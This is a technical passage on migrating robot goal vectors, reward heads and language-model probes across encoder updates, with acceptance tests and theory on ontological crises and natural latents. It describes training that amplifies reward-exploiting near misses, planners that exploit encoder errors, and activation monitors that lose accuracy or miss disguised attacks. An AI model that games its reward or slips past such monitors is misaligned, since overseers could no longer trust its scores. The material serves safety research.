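where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. Here it was about 17%. Most of the other failures made little progress and were easy to recognise, so they hid the reward's weakness.

The rise in wrong-drawer failures follows from how this kind of training works. It rewards high scores and penalises the policy for moving away from its original behaviour, with a weight β. When β is large, the share p(c) of attempts with outcome c changes at the rate

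d log p(c) / d(1/β) = mean reward for c − mean reward for all attempts.

Training makes an outcome more common if it scores above average, even if successes score higher. The mean reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so both became more common and attempts that achieved little became less common. With stronger optimisation, the outcomes with the very highest scores become the most common. In two further training runs, wrong-drawer failures had the very highest scores, and the success rate fell.

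The effect also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials of each policy, Robometer training raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5% and the rate of wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that an engineer can make before training. The engineer runs the original policy, labels its attempts, and sees whether the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. The check was right in all nine cases tested, including seven predicted in advance. In one cube-stacking task, it correctly predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong, and the rate at which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%.

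These experiments used a reward model rather than a distance to a stored goal, but a migrated goal could have the same weakness. A converted "middle drawer open" vector might lie almost as close to pictures of an open upper drawer as to pictures of an open middle drawer. If most test pictures show closed drawers, the goal will still get a high accuracy score. For a policy in training, the owner should compare the near misses with the average attempt. A planner that picks the single best future needs a stricter test, because it will choose wrongly if even one near miss scores above every real success.

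### Distance to the goal is imperfect anyway

A planner can fail to reach a goal even when the stored goal vector is perfectly preserved. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the world model with the real simulator, and the embedding distance with the true distance of the robot's gripper and the objects from their targets. Planning five steps ahead, the robot succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. A robot may have to move its gripper around an object before grasping it, and a short plan that covers only this detour scores worse than one that heads straight for the target.

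With learned models, success on distant goals was 30% when the robot planned five steps at a time and replanned from new pictures. Supplying nearby subgoals from an expert demonstration raised it to 76%. The planner could reliably choose good actions five to ten steps ahead, depending on which of five frozen encoders it used. An encoder update could therefore put a goal beyond the planner's range even if the goal is re-encoded correctly.

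Distances between embeddings can also reflect how similar two positions look rather than how far apart they are to travel. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, found that a position just across a wall from the goal can look very similar to it, even when the only route is through a distant doorway. They kept the encoder and world model fixed and trained a small adapter to correct the distances. They trained it on successful trips, assuming that later images are usually closer to the goal than earlier ones. Success rose from 54% to 98% in 50 test cases, and from 6 out of 25 to 24 out of 25 when the goal was in the other room. Like a reward head, such an adapter depends on the encoder it was trained with, so it also has to be replaced when the encoder is updated.

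An encoder can record the right information in an embedding without that information having much effect on the distance between embeddings. In a cube-moving task, Hu and colleagues could recover most of the cube's position from the embeddings of one world model, LeWM. Yet the correlation between embedding distances and true distances was 0.00, compared with 0.46 for DINO-WM. Training LeWM to align the two kinds of distance raised planning success by 6.5 points on this task. After an update, the new embedding therefore has to contain the cube's position, and that position has to affect the distance to the goal.

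*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) notes that embedding distance can have many local minima, where every small change to a plan increases the distance even though a much better plan exists. In *AnyGoal* (2026), changing the goals made some models' predictions more accurate but their planning less successful.

One recent result seems to suggest that goal vectors hardly matter. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave maze-running agents an exact description of each goal, listing its true walking distance from a set of landmarks. The average success rate over five tasks was 48%, compared with 51% for a learned description. They then corrupted the exact descriptions in one large maze, sometimes so badly that the order of distant goals was roughly reversed, but average success never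 changed by more than 7.6 percentage points. Giving the agent a better description of its own position helped far more than improving the goal description.

An operator still needs to be careful with stored goals. Each agent could learn what its corrupted descriptions stood for because they stayed the same throughout training. A planner that only measures distance has no chance to learn this, and neither does a trained agent if somebody changes its goal vectors after training.

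### An acceptance test for one migrated goal

Because distance was imperfect before the update too, a test of a migrated goal needs the old system as a baseline and a person to say what the goal was meant to be. The owner should set the pass marks in advance and use four kinds of evidence:

1. **Known successes.** Collect real pictures in which the job is done, from different angles and in different light. The new system should count them as reached.
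2. **Near misses.** Collect pictures that look like progress but aren't good enough, such as the kitchen seen from the doorway, a similar room, or the right action on the wrong object. The new system should reject them.
3. **States the planner finds.** Run the updated agent from new starting positions, in a simulator or under supervision, and save a real picture wherever it stops and reports success. Include some longer searches than usual. In a simulator, the owner can also carry out the best plan after each round, as Tian and colleagues did, to see whether further searching makes it worse.
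4. **The old verdict.** Score all these pictures with the old encoder, goal and threshold, and ask a person to judge at least the disagreements.

Suppose the household robot's kitchen goal gives these results:

| Pictures | Total | Reached, old system | Reached, new system | Reached, owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known successes | 40 | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| Near misses | 40 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Where the updated robot stopped | 60 | 41 | 60 | 43 |

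On the 80 pictures chosen in advance, the new system makes only two more mistakes than the old one (four instead of two), but the owner rejects 17 of the 60 places where the updated robot stopped. If the owner accepts all 41 places that the old system accepted, plus two more, then those two are improvements and the 17 are errors that the old system would have caught.

The owner should also run the old agent from the same starting positions. Its planner's search can exploit errors in the old encoder, so the old agent may stop in different wrong places. If it stops in the wrong place in 15 of 60 runs, the update has changed which mistakes the robot makes more than how many it makes. If it does so in only one run, the update has clearly made the robot stop in the wrong place more often.

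Sixty stops are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to rule out a rare one. Even if all 60 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 stops, all correct.

If the goal fails the test, the engineers can add the 17 pictures to the paired sample and fit the map again. They then need to repeat the test from new starting positions, because correcting the map in those 17 places may only lead the planner to other places where it is wrong. If the old encoder no longer runs, the engineers can use its saved results for the pictures chosen in advance, but a person has to judge every new place where the robot stops.

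## Stored reward heads and concept directions

A stored goal is a point, so an operator can convert it by applying the map from the old space to the new one. A concept direction needs a different rule because it is a list of weights for scoring positions. Converting it as if it were a point can reverse its ranking of states.

### Why a direction moves differently from a point

Suppose a backward map gives old embeddings from new ones as old = B·new + b. The old detector's score is then

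w·old = w·(B·new + b) = (Bᵀw)·new + w·b.

The new direction is Bᵀw. The constant w·b shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect rankings, but a detector with a threshold must include it. Bᵀw follows the same rule as the (A⁻¹)ᵀw given earlier for an invertible update A, but it doesn't require an inverse, so it also works when the encoders have different numbers of dimensions.

Weights change in the opposite way to positions. Similarly, if a shop starts measuring cloth in centimetres instead of metres, every measured length becomes 100 times larger, so the price per unit must become 100 times smaller to keep the total price the same.

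Suppose the household robot scores a kitchen's tidiness with w = (1, 1). The first number in each embedding rises as the table gets clearer, and the second rises as the sink empties. The new encoder doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged, so B halves the first number, and the correct new direction is (0.5, 1). Moving w forward as if it were a point would incorrectly give (2, 1).

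| Kitchen | Old embedding | New embedding | Old score | Score with (0.5, 1) | Score with (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear table, dishes in the sink | (0.9, 0.2) | (1.8, 0.2) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Cluttered table, empty sink | (0.4, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.9) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Scoring with the wrong direction ranks the wrong kitchen higher, even though the cosine between (2, 1) and (0.5, 1) is 0.8. Leaving w unchanged at (1, 1) also reverses the order, with scores of 2.0 and 1.7.

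The two rules agree when the update is an orthogonal map Q. The backward map is then Qᵀ, whose transpose is Q, so Q transforms both points and directions. With uniform scaling, the rules give the same direction but different lengths, so rankings stay the same but thresholds may no longer be valid.

A reward head with several layers can be translated too. If its first layer computes W₁z + b₁, then

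W₁(B·new + b) + b₁ = (W₁B)·new + (W₁b + b₁).

The operator replaces the first layer's weights with W₁B and its constant with W₁b + b₁, and leaves the other layers unchanged. This works only for linear and affine maps. If the map is a neural network, the operator has to run it on every state before the old head can score that state.

Before applying w, many detectors also subtract a saved average from each number in the embedding and divide the result by a saved standard deviation. These saved values are part of the detector. To include them in the weights and constant, the operator can divide each weight by the corresponding standard deviation and adjust the constant, then apply the rule above.

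### What happens under the wrong rule

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested both rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, three language models from different developers. They fitted affine maps between the models' internal vectors on 12,800 neutral texts, then moved linear probes for truthfulness and for positive sentiment from each model to the others.

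The measure of success is AUROC, for which guessing scores 0.5. The table shows each moved probe's AUROC above 0.5 as a percentage of the same figure for the new model's own probe. For example, if the new model's own probe scores 0.9 and the moved one scores 0.86, the moved probe keeps 0.36/0.40, or 90%.

| How they moved the probe | Four pairs into Gemma | Eight other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule, affine map | 86–91% | 81–91% |
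| Forward, as if it were a point | −10% to 17% | 62–87% |
| Best rotation | 57–90% | 80–95% |

Probes moved with the wrong rule became almost useless in Gemma, but in the other models some did nearly as well as correctly moved probes. An engineer could therefore use the wrong rule and not notice, because the probes might still perform well.

The forward rule is correct for steering vectors, which engineers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. A steering vector is the difference between two states, so the constant cancels when the vector is mapped to the new encoder. In all twelve pairs, steering vectors worked better under the forward rule than under the probe rule. Because the correct rule depends on what a direction is used for, anyone who saves a direction should also record its intended use.

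It may also be unwise to use the same vector to measure a concept and to steer a model. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference between the average true and average false vectors, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. This matters if a probe is used as a reward, because pushing a state along the probe's direction w raises the probe's score most directly but apparently does much less than the difference vector to make the model favour true answers. The experiment did not involve training a model on the score, so it doesn't show how large the problem would be in training.

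### Using an old detector unchanged

If an update only trains the old model further, an old detector may work without any translation.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. Some updates were quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. Others were fine-tuning with LoRA, or with QLoRA, which fine-tunes a model that is already quantised. The tests covered 2,520 cases, counting different layers and training samples separately.

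| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

This makes sense, since quantisation is meant to reproduce the same model with fewer computing resources, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. The type of probe also mattered. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, while probes trained on XSTest did so in only 8%. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use similar words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to remove personal information from text, which probably explains part of the damage to the personal-information probes.

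Tsatsos also used XSTest but tested much heavier updates. Each of four base models had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. Despite the rotation described earlier, the old probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

A probe's score depends only on how far a state lies along w, so movement perpendicular to w doesn't change it. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two round clouds of equal size, an old probe at an angle θ to the new direction would keep cos θ of the separation between them. For the reasoning models this predicts 82–86%, but the old probes kept 88–98%. Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts. The angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor test of whether a detector still works.

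The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. On a second collection of benign prompts that sound harmful, the probes used the same default threshold for every model and wrongly flagged 29–42% of prompts in the base models and 38–68% in the reasoning models. A reward that only ranks answers might still work after such an update, but a filter that blocks everything above a fixed score would block many more harmless requests.

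The high false-alarm rate in the base models also suggests that the probes partly detected whether a request sounds harmful. On the second collection, the probes beat a text-only classifier by only 0.03 to 0.20 in AUROC. An encoder update that preserves such a probe perfectly also preserves its tendency to flag requests because they sound harmful.

### Mixed results for anchors

Even on XSTest, old probes sometimes perform worse after a model is updated. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests. The AUROC of the ordinary probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10. Duan's XSTest probes had continued to work well on models including Qwen2.5-7B, and it is unclear why the results differ.

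They compared these probes with ones that describe each prompt by its angular distances from a fixed set of anchor prompts. Some of the anchor-based probes read one layer of the model, and others combined six.

| Model | Ordinary probe, one layer | Anchors, one layer | Anchors, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0–9.8 points lost | 4.0–7.4 | 3.3–4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8–8.1 | 6.5–13.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

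The six-layer version was clearly the most stable, but part of its advantage could come from combining layers rather than from the anchors, because the ordinary probes used only one layer at a time. On the larger model, using anchors with one layer usually did worse than using no anchors.

These results also used the anchor vectors saved from the old model. Embedding the anchors again with the updated model roughly halved the losses of the one-layer probes on the larger model, but with 512 training examples, it raised the losses of the six-layer probes on the smaller model from about 3.5 points to about 6. Perhaps the saved vectors worked because fine-tuning had changed the model only slightly. With an unrelated new model, an operator would have to embed the anchors again.

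Bakker and Louizos also tested that case. In their main tests, anchor-based probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC on average when moved to a different model. But a probe that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem scored only 52.4 on GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, where guessing would score 50. A probe trained directly on that model scored 78.7, so the information was present in the new model but the transferred probe failed to detect it. Discovering this failure required some labelled answers from the new model.

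### Why a better-fitting map can be worse

When an old detector fails on an updated model, the operator can fit a map between the two models and use it to translate the detector. Duan fitted the map using unlabelled texts that both models had processed. In a separate set of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. The standard was fairly loose, since a repair only had to recover half the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but typical results were much better. Probes for personal information returned to an AUROC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

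Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found that the map with the smallest error on held-out text can be the wrong choice. They moved probes between all 30 ordered pairs of six models, using four tasks: recognising harmful conversations, unsafe prompts, true statements and hard maths problems. They fitted the maps on unlabelled sentences from Wikipedia articles.

With 600 sentences, a rotation produced vectors with an average cosine of 0.60 to the correct ones. Five more flexible kinds of map, including ridge regression (a linear fit that penalises large weights) and neural networks, reached 0.66 to 0.71. Yet probes moved by the rotation had a typical AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for those moved by the other maps. With 20,000 sentences, the rotation explained 41% of the variance in held-out vectors, even after rescaling, while ridge regression, a kernel method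 and the neural networks explained 58–66%, but the probes it moved still performed best.

The reason is that map error is an average, and most of it comes from the directions in which ordinary text varies most. In these models, the most variable quarter of directions accounted for 97.3% of the variance. A regression can reduce its average error by shrinking the other directions, which are hard to predict, because errors there add little to the average. Ridge regression shrank the least variable quarter about seven times as much as the most variable quarter. But 20% of the truthfulness probe's squared length and 40% of the maths probe's lay outside the most variable quarter.

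Suppose, for example, that the old and new encoders are identical, and that each embedding consists of two independent numbers with variances of 97 and 3. The perfect map between the encoders would leave every embedding unchanged. One imperfect map preserves the first number but shrinks the second to a seventh of its size. Another rotates every embedding by 12 degrees.

| Map | Average squared error | What it does to w = (1, 1) | Cosine with the correct w |
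|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks the second number | 2.2 | (1, 0.14) | 0.80 |
| Rotates by 12 degrees | 4.4 | turns it by 12 degrees | 0.98 |

The rotation has twice the average error but moves the detector far more accurately. An operator who chose a map by its average error would pick the one that nearly deletes half of the concept.

This finding compares different kinds of map. More sentences improved the rotation slightly, from 0.882 to 0.891, so a lower error may still be a good sign among maps of the same kind. A rotation isn't always the best choice, since it was much worse than ridge regression at moving sentiment probes into Gemma in Sadeghi and Becker's tests. The map's error is useful for finding bugs, but the acceptance test should use the translated detector. The owner can measure how well it separates labelled examples. If there are none, the owner can only check whether it agrees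 with the old detector on relevant texts.

Alpman and Altun also raised the average result from 0.88 to 0.90 by fitting the map on unlabelled text from the same kind of task. Most of the gain came from truthfulness. Someone translating a kitchen detector should therefore include many examples of kitchens in the paired sample.

### Which detectors travel well

The old detector's training method also affects how well it can be translated. A simple method, mean difference, subtracts the average vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. Logistic regression is usually more accurate on the original model because it also uses small, reliable differences in directions where the embeddings vary little, but those directions match poorly between models. In Alpman and Altun's first 12 pairs, mean-difference probes for unsafe prompts scored 0.97 after translation, compared with 0.91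 for logistic regression.

Training the old probe on more data could make it perform worse on the new model. For truthfulness, a larger training set raised one type of probe's score from 0.83 to 0.89 on its own model but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.62 on the new one. An owner who expects to translate a detector later could save a mean-difference version alongside the more accurate one. The extra version takes almost no space, but the two may not detect quite the same thing.

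Some properties belong to the model rather than the input. Alpman and Altun used a logistic probe to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 on the model it was trained on to 0.62 on others. Much of the drop came from the models giving in on different prompts, which changed the correct labels. A reward for admitting ignorance could have the same problem. The new model may easily answer a question that the old one couldn't, and a faithfully translated detector would then reward the new model for saying "I don't know".

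A translated detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss many attacks. When an attacker could make 20 attempts to disguise a malicious prompt, the translated detector's AUROC was still 0.95. But at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 50% of the attacks, compared with 83% for a detector trained on the new model. Training a model against a reward is also a search for inputs or outputs that score well, so performance under attack may be a better guide to a reward's reliability than accuracy on ordinary examples.

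### Heads that train along with the encoder

In some agents, the encoder never stops learning, so engineers would have to translate the reward head repeatedly. They usually keep training the head with the encoder instead.

In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) studied this in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and practises inside it. The agent learned four small grid-world tasks in sequence, such as fetching a key to open a door. It stored all its experience, including the rewards, and kept using it to train the world model, which contains the reward head.

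To test what the reward head had retained, Nijjer compared its predictions at moments of real success with those at moments with no reward. For the task whose behaviour the agent always forgot, the gap between the two at the end of training was 99%, 106% and 101% of its original size in the three runs. The head also gave no false rewards when the agent failed. But the agent's average return on that task had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.51, below the pass mark of 0.6.

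The embeddings had drifted during this time. When a saved policy head, the part that chooses actions, received newly encoded states from the forgotten task, it no longer favoured its old actions. In a harsher test without stored experience, Nijjer froze the policy after the first task while the encoder continued to learn. The frozen policy's return on that task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07. Neither test included a frozen reward head. Its predictions would probably get worse too, because it would receive the same drifting embeddings.

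The agent used the surviving reward knowledge to relearn the lost skill without any new experience. With the world model frozen, it imagined attempts at the task, scored them with the model's own heads and learned to copy the best quarter. This worked in all three runs, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same imagined attempts failed in all three. An agent can therefore lose a behaviour even when the reward for it is preserved.

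The imagined attempts also exposed a fault in how Nijjer used the heads. One task involved crossing a gap in lava and usually took about ten steps, but the agent imagined fifteen, and the scoring rule kept adding up predictions after the imagined attempt had ended. The reward head was accurate on real states but had not been trained to score steps after the end of an attempt. The agent passed that task in only 19–42% of later checks, and in 67–100% after Nijjer corrected the rule.

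### Keeping the meaning as well as the accuracy

The simulator supplied the success labels for Nijjer's reward head, and the agent stored all of them. This was a great advantage because the head had to match the same labels however much the encoder changed.

Without those labels, a reward head can fit the updated encoder perfectly and still come to reward something different. Suppose the household robot's reward head learned "tidy kitchen" from an owner who wanted the dishes put away. After an update, the engineers retrain it on new pictures labelled by people who accept dishes on a drying rack. The head may be 98% accurate on the new pictures, and no test on them would show that it now rewards a different result. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it needs no unusual assumptions.

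Keeping the old labels helps, but it may not be enough. If the stored pictures show every tidy kitchen in daylight and every messy one in the dark, a head can fit all the labels by measuring brightness. The old encoder may have barely recorded brightness, so the old head used the dishes instead. If the new encoder records brightness strongly, refitting on the same pictures could produce a head that detects daylight. The owner therefore needs to keep examples that separate the intended meaning from likely substitutes, such as a tidy kitchen at night and a messy one in the sun. The owner should also keep the original pictures and the labellers' instructions with the labels.

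### Translate, refit or keep training

The owner of a reward head or concept direction has three main ways to carry it through an update.

| Policy | What it needs | What it tries to preserve | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate it | Inputs that both encoders have embedded | The old scores, including their mistakes | The map distorts the directions that matter |
| Refit it from stored examples | Original inputs and labels | The labelled judgements | A different rule fits the same labels |
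| Keep training it with the encoder | Stored examples throughout training | Accuracy on whatever it trains on | New data changes the meaning |

Refitting is usually the best choice when the labelled examples are still available. In 42 cases that Duan examined, probes retrained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Refitting may also need few examples. Alpman and Altun calculated that, to match a translated probe, a new one needs at most 4 labels for unsafe prompts, 19 for harmful conversations, 21 for truthfulness and 57 for maths problems. They recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available. Refitting is also safer when the new model comes from a different family, as the failure on GPT-OSS showed, or when another model will train against the reward. If the property belongs to the model itself, the owner has to collect new labels before refitting.

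Translation makes most sense when the labels are gone, or when privacy rules or a supplier block access to them. The evidence is strongest when the new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one. After translating, the owner should reset the threshold on ordinary inputs from the system's actual use. In Alpman and Altun's tests, a threshold set to give 5% false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts gave 31% on XSTest.

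Continuous training suits an encoder that changes throughout the agent's life, if the old labelled experience stays in the training data. For an encoder updated once or twice a year, it offers little that refitting doesn't, and it gives the reward's meaning more chances to drift. Freezing the old encoder and using it only to compute the reward makes all three policies unnecessary, as long as that encoder can process the inputs the agent needs to score.

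An owner who can both translate and refit should probably do both, because the two methods fail in different ways. Suppose the translated and refitted heads agree on 960 of 1,000 new kitchen pictures. A person needs to look at only the other 40. If the refitted head is wrong on most of those 40, and nearly all of them were taken at night, the head has probably learned to detect daylight.

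## When the new model represents the world differently

Translating or refitting a reward only works if the new model can still represent what was rewarded under the old one. An update may also change which situations the model represents alike. If so, the stored goal may no longer have a clear meaning, however accurately the operator converts its coordinates.

### Ontological crises

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses "ontology" for an agent's model of its environment and assumes that the agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in that model. If the agent replaces the model, the utility function has no values for the new states. De Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might have to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, using a model that defines temperature by the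 movement of atoms. If a quantum model without clearly defined atoms replaces this one, the agent can't work out how well it is doing.

Defining the goal on raw sensor readings avoids the crisis, because the readings don't depend on the model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent's builders care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy for it that the agent may learn to manipulate.

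He proposes a function φ from new states to old ones. If U is the old utility function, the new one is

U_new(s) = U(φ(s)),

so each new state is worth as much as the old state it corresponds to. A backward map does the same for embeddings. If φ gives probabilities for several old states instead of a single answer, the new value is the average of theirs.

Instead of using paired inputs, de Blanc fits φ by comparing the two models' predictions, together with a second map ψ from old states to new ones. For each action, let T₀ and T₁ be the old and new models' tables of probabilities for moving from one state to another, and let A₀ and A₁ be their tables of what the agent would observe in each state. The fit aims for

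ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ and A₀φ ≈ A₁,

and for the same with the two models' roles exchanged. In other words, translating a state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give the new model's own prediction.

### The corridor

De Blanc tested the method on a corridor that has four places in the agent's old model and five in the new one. The agent can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The table shows the best fit from ten runs, with an extra column for a different goal, standing in old place 3.

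| New place | Corresponding old place | Value, goal at old place 4 | Value, goal at old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is preserved, because only the right end has any value in the new model. But this was an easy case, since the agent can see when it is at the right end and could have found its goal from that observation alone.

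De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite list of states, and an encoder that outputs 768 continuous numbers has no such list. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. The search ended at several solutions depending on where it started, and it would take too much computation for large models.

Part of the idea could still be useful for an agent with a latent world model. Engineers can convert a new embedding with the backward map, then run the old predictor on it to predict the result of an action. They can also run the new predictor first and convert its output. If the two results differ by much more than the old predictor's usual error, the map or the new predictor is unreliable for planning, even if the map converts individual images well.

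### When one concept becomes two

The last column of the table shows what can happen when an old concept splits. Old place 3 was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, these descriptions fit different places, 3 and 4 respectively. The fitted map gives place 4 full value and place 3 half, although nobody decided that the distance from the right end matters more.

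When the new encoder splits one old concept in two, the new utility function needs a value for each part, so every map between the encoders has to determine both values. Suppose a household robot's goal was a cup on the shelf, and its old encoder represented mugs and glasses alike. A backward map sends both to the old "cup" vector, so either one satisfies the goal. This is a sensible default because it leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged.

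A forward map can't do this, because it turns the stored vector into a single new one. Suppose the new encoder places mugs at (1, 0) and glasses at (0, 1), and the paired sample contains 80 mugs and 20 glasses. Minimising the squared distance puts the converted goal at the sample average, (0.8, 0.2), which is 0.28 from a mug and 1.13 from a glass. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot now accepts only mugs, because the sample contained more of them.

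### When two concepts become one

Suppose the old encoder distinguished a kitchen with the stove off from one with a burner on, and the new encoder gives both the same embedding. The owner's goal was worth 1 with the stove off and 0 with it on. Any function of the new embedding must give both kitchens the same score c. If the stove is off in 90% of the pictures, the average squared error is

0.9(1 − c)² + 0.1c²,

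which is smallest at c = 0.9, where it equals 0.09. More data or a more flexible map can't reduce it any further.

The robot now scores 0.9 whether or not the burner is on, so it gains nothing by turning the burner off, even though an average error of 0.09 may look acceptable. The score is also right on average only if the stove is off as often as it was in the old pictures, and it would stay at 0.9 if the updated robot began leaving the burner on. The owner would have to keep the old encoder for this goal or give the robot another way to check the stove.

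### When the old concept was a mistake

Suppose the owner wants clean plates on the rack, but the old encoder represented clean and slightly greasy plates alike. The new encoder separates them. A backward map that reproduces the old embeddings exactly also reproduces the old encoder's mistake. It sends both kinds of plate to the same old vector, so the robot still counts slightly greasy plates as a finished job.

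Mathematically, this case is the same as the mugs and glasses. One old concept has become two, and the map treats both parts alike. Treating them alike is a mistake here only because this owner cares about grease.

No compatibility score can detect whether the map preserves what the owner wanted. A second owner might save the same photograph as a goal but only want the plates out of the sink. Both owners would have the same encoders, stored vector and map, so any score computed from these would be the same for both, even though the map is right for the second owner and wrong for the first. A score for agreement with the old encoder would even favour the map that is wrong for the first owner, because it would count every rejected greasy plate as an error.

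Asking the owner to review disagreements between the old and translated goals wouldn't help either, because both accept greasy plates. The engineers would do better to take the states that the old system accepted, group them by their new embeddings, and show the owner a few from each group. If greasy plates form one of the groups, the owner can say whether they should count.

### The pointers problem

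Asking people can also fail, because they may not see what matters to them. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, but few of the pictures show any sign of it. The AI may learn that people mainly object to mass graves appearing in the news. An owner who judges plates from photographs could mislead the robot in the same way, since a thin film of grease may not show.

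People value things in their own model of the world, such as other people's happiness, which they infer and never observe directly. Wentworth calls these latent variables. People want others to actually be happy, not just to appear happy. But a latent variable is defined only within the model that contains it. The pointers problem is to find what corresponds to it in the physical world or in another model, and to say what "corresponds" means. Sometimes nothing corresponds to it. For example, if someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, an AI can't satisfy the wish as stated.

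Wentworth is more hopeful about concepts like "tree". Examining one tree tells an observer something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

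- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, in bits.

Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any two separate portions give almost the same temperature reading. Once the temperature is known, measuring the molecules in one portion gives almost no further information about those in the other.

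The theorem guarantees that a natural latent in the first model is a function of any latent in the second model that satisfies mediation. Mediation means that the second latent captures everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Redundancy means that the temperature is one of those things, so the second latent must contain enough information to determine it.

Among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural ones are guaranteed to be recoverable from every latent the second model is permitted to use. The second model could use X₁ itself as its latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is fixed. It could also use X₂, for the same reason. A concept recoverable from every permitted latent must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

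De Blanc's agent could therefore keep its temperature goal under the quantum model if that model makes the same predictions about the gas and the model's variables account for everything the two portions share.

The conditions can also hold approximately. If the new latent misses mediation by ε_med bits and the old concept misses redundancy by at most ε_red bits, then

H(old concept | new latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

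Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The second batch almost always reveals which side was more common in the first, and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. By the formula, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

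For a stored goal, X₁ and X₂ could be photographs of a room from opposite corners. Either photograph shows that the room is a kitchen, so "kitchen" passes the redundancy test. A burner visible from only one corner fails the test, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a goal that depends on it. If both photographs show the burner but the new encoder does not represent it, the encoder fails the mediation test instead.

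Checking mediation in a trained network is much harder than checking redundancy. The engineers can test redundancy by training a classifier to recognise the concept from each photograph separately. To check mediation, they would have to show that the two photographs share no information beyond what the embedding records. An image encoder doesn't supply the probabilities needed to calculate this, and failing to find other shared information doesn't prove that there is none.

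The assumption of equal predictions is also awkward, because developers usually update a model to improve its predictions. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell note that a latent can stop being natural after a very small change to the predicted probabilities, which they describe as a potential weakness. A follow-up post, *a robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024), offers a partial remedy for predictions that combine several models. If a latent stays natural when the models' weights in the mixture change, it is approximately natural for each model separately.

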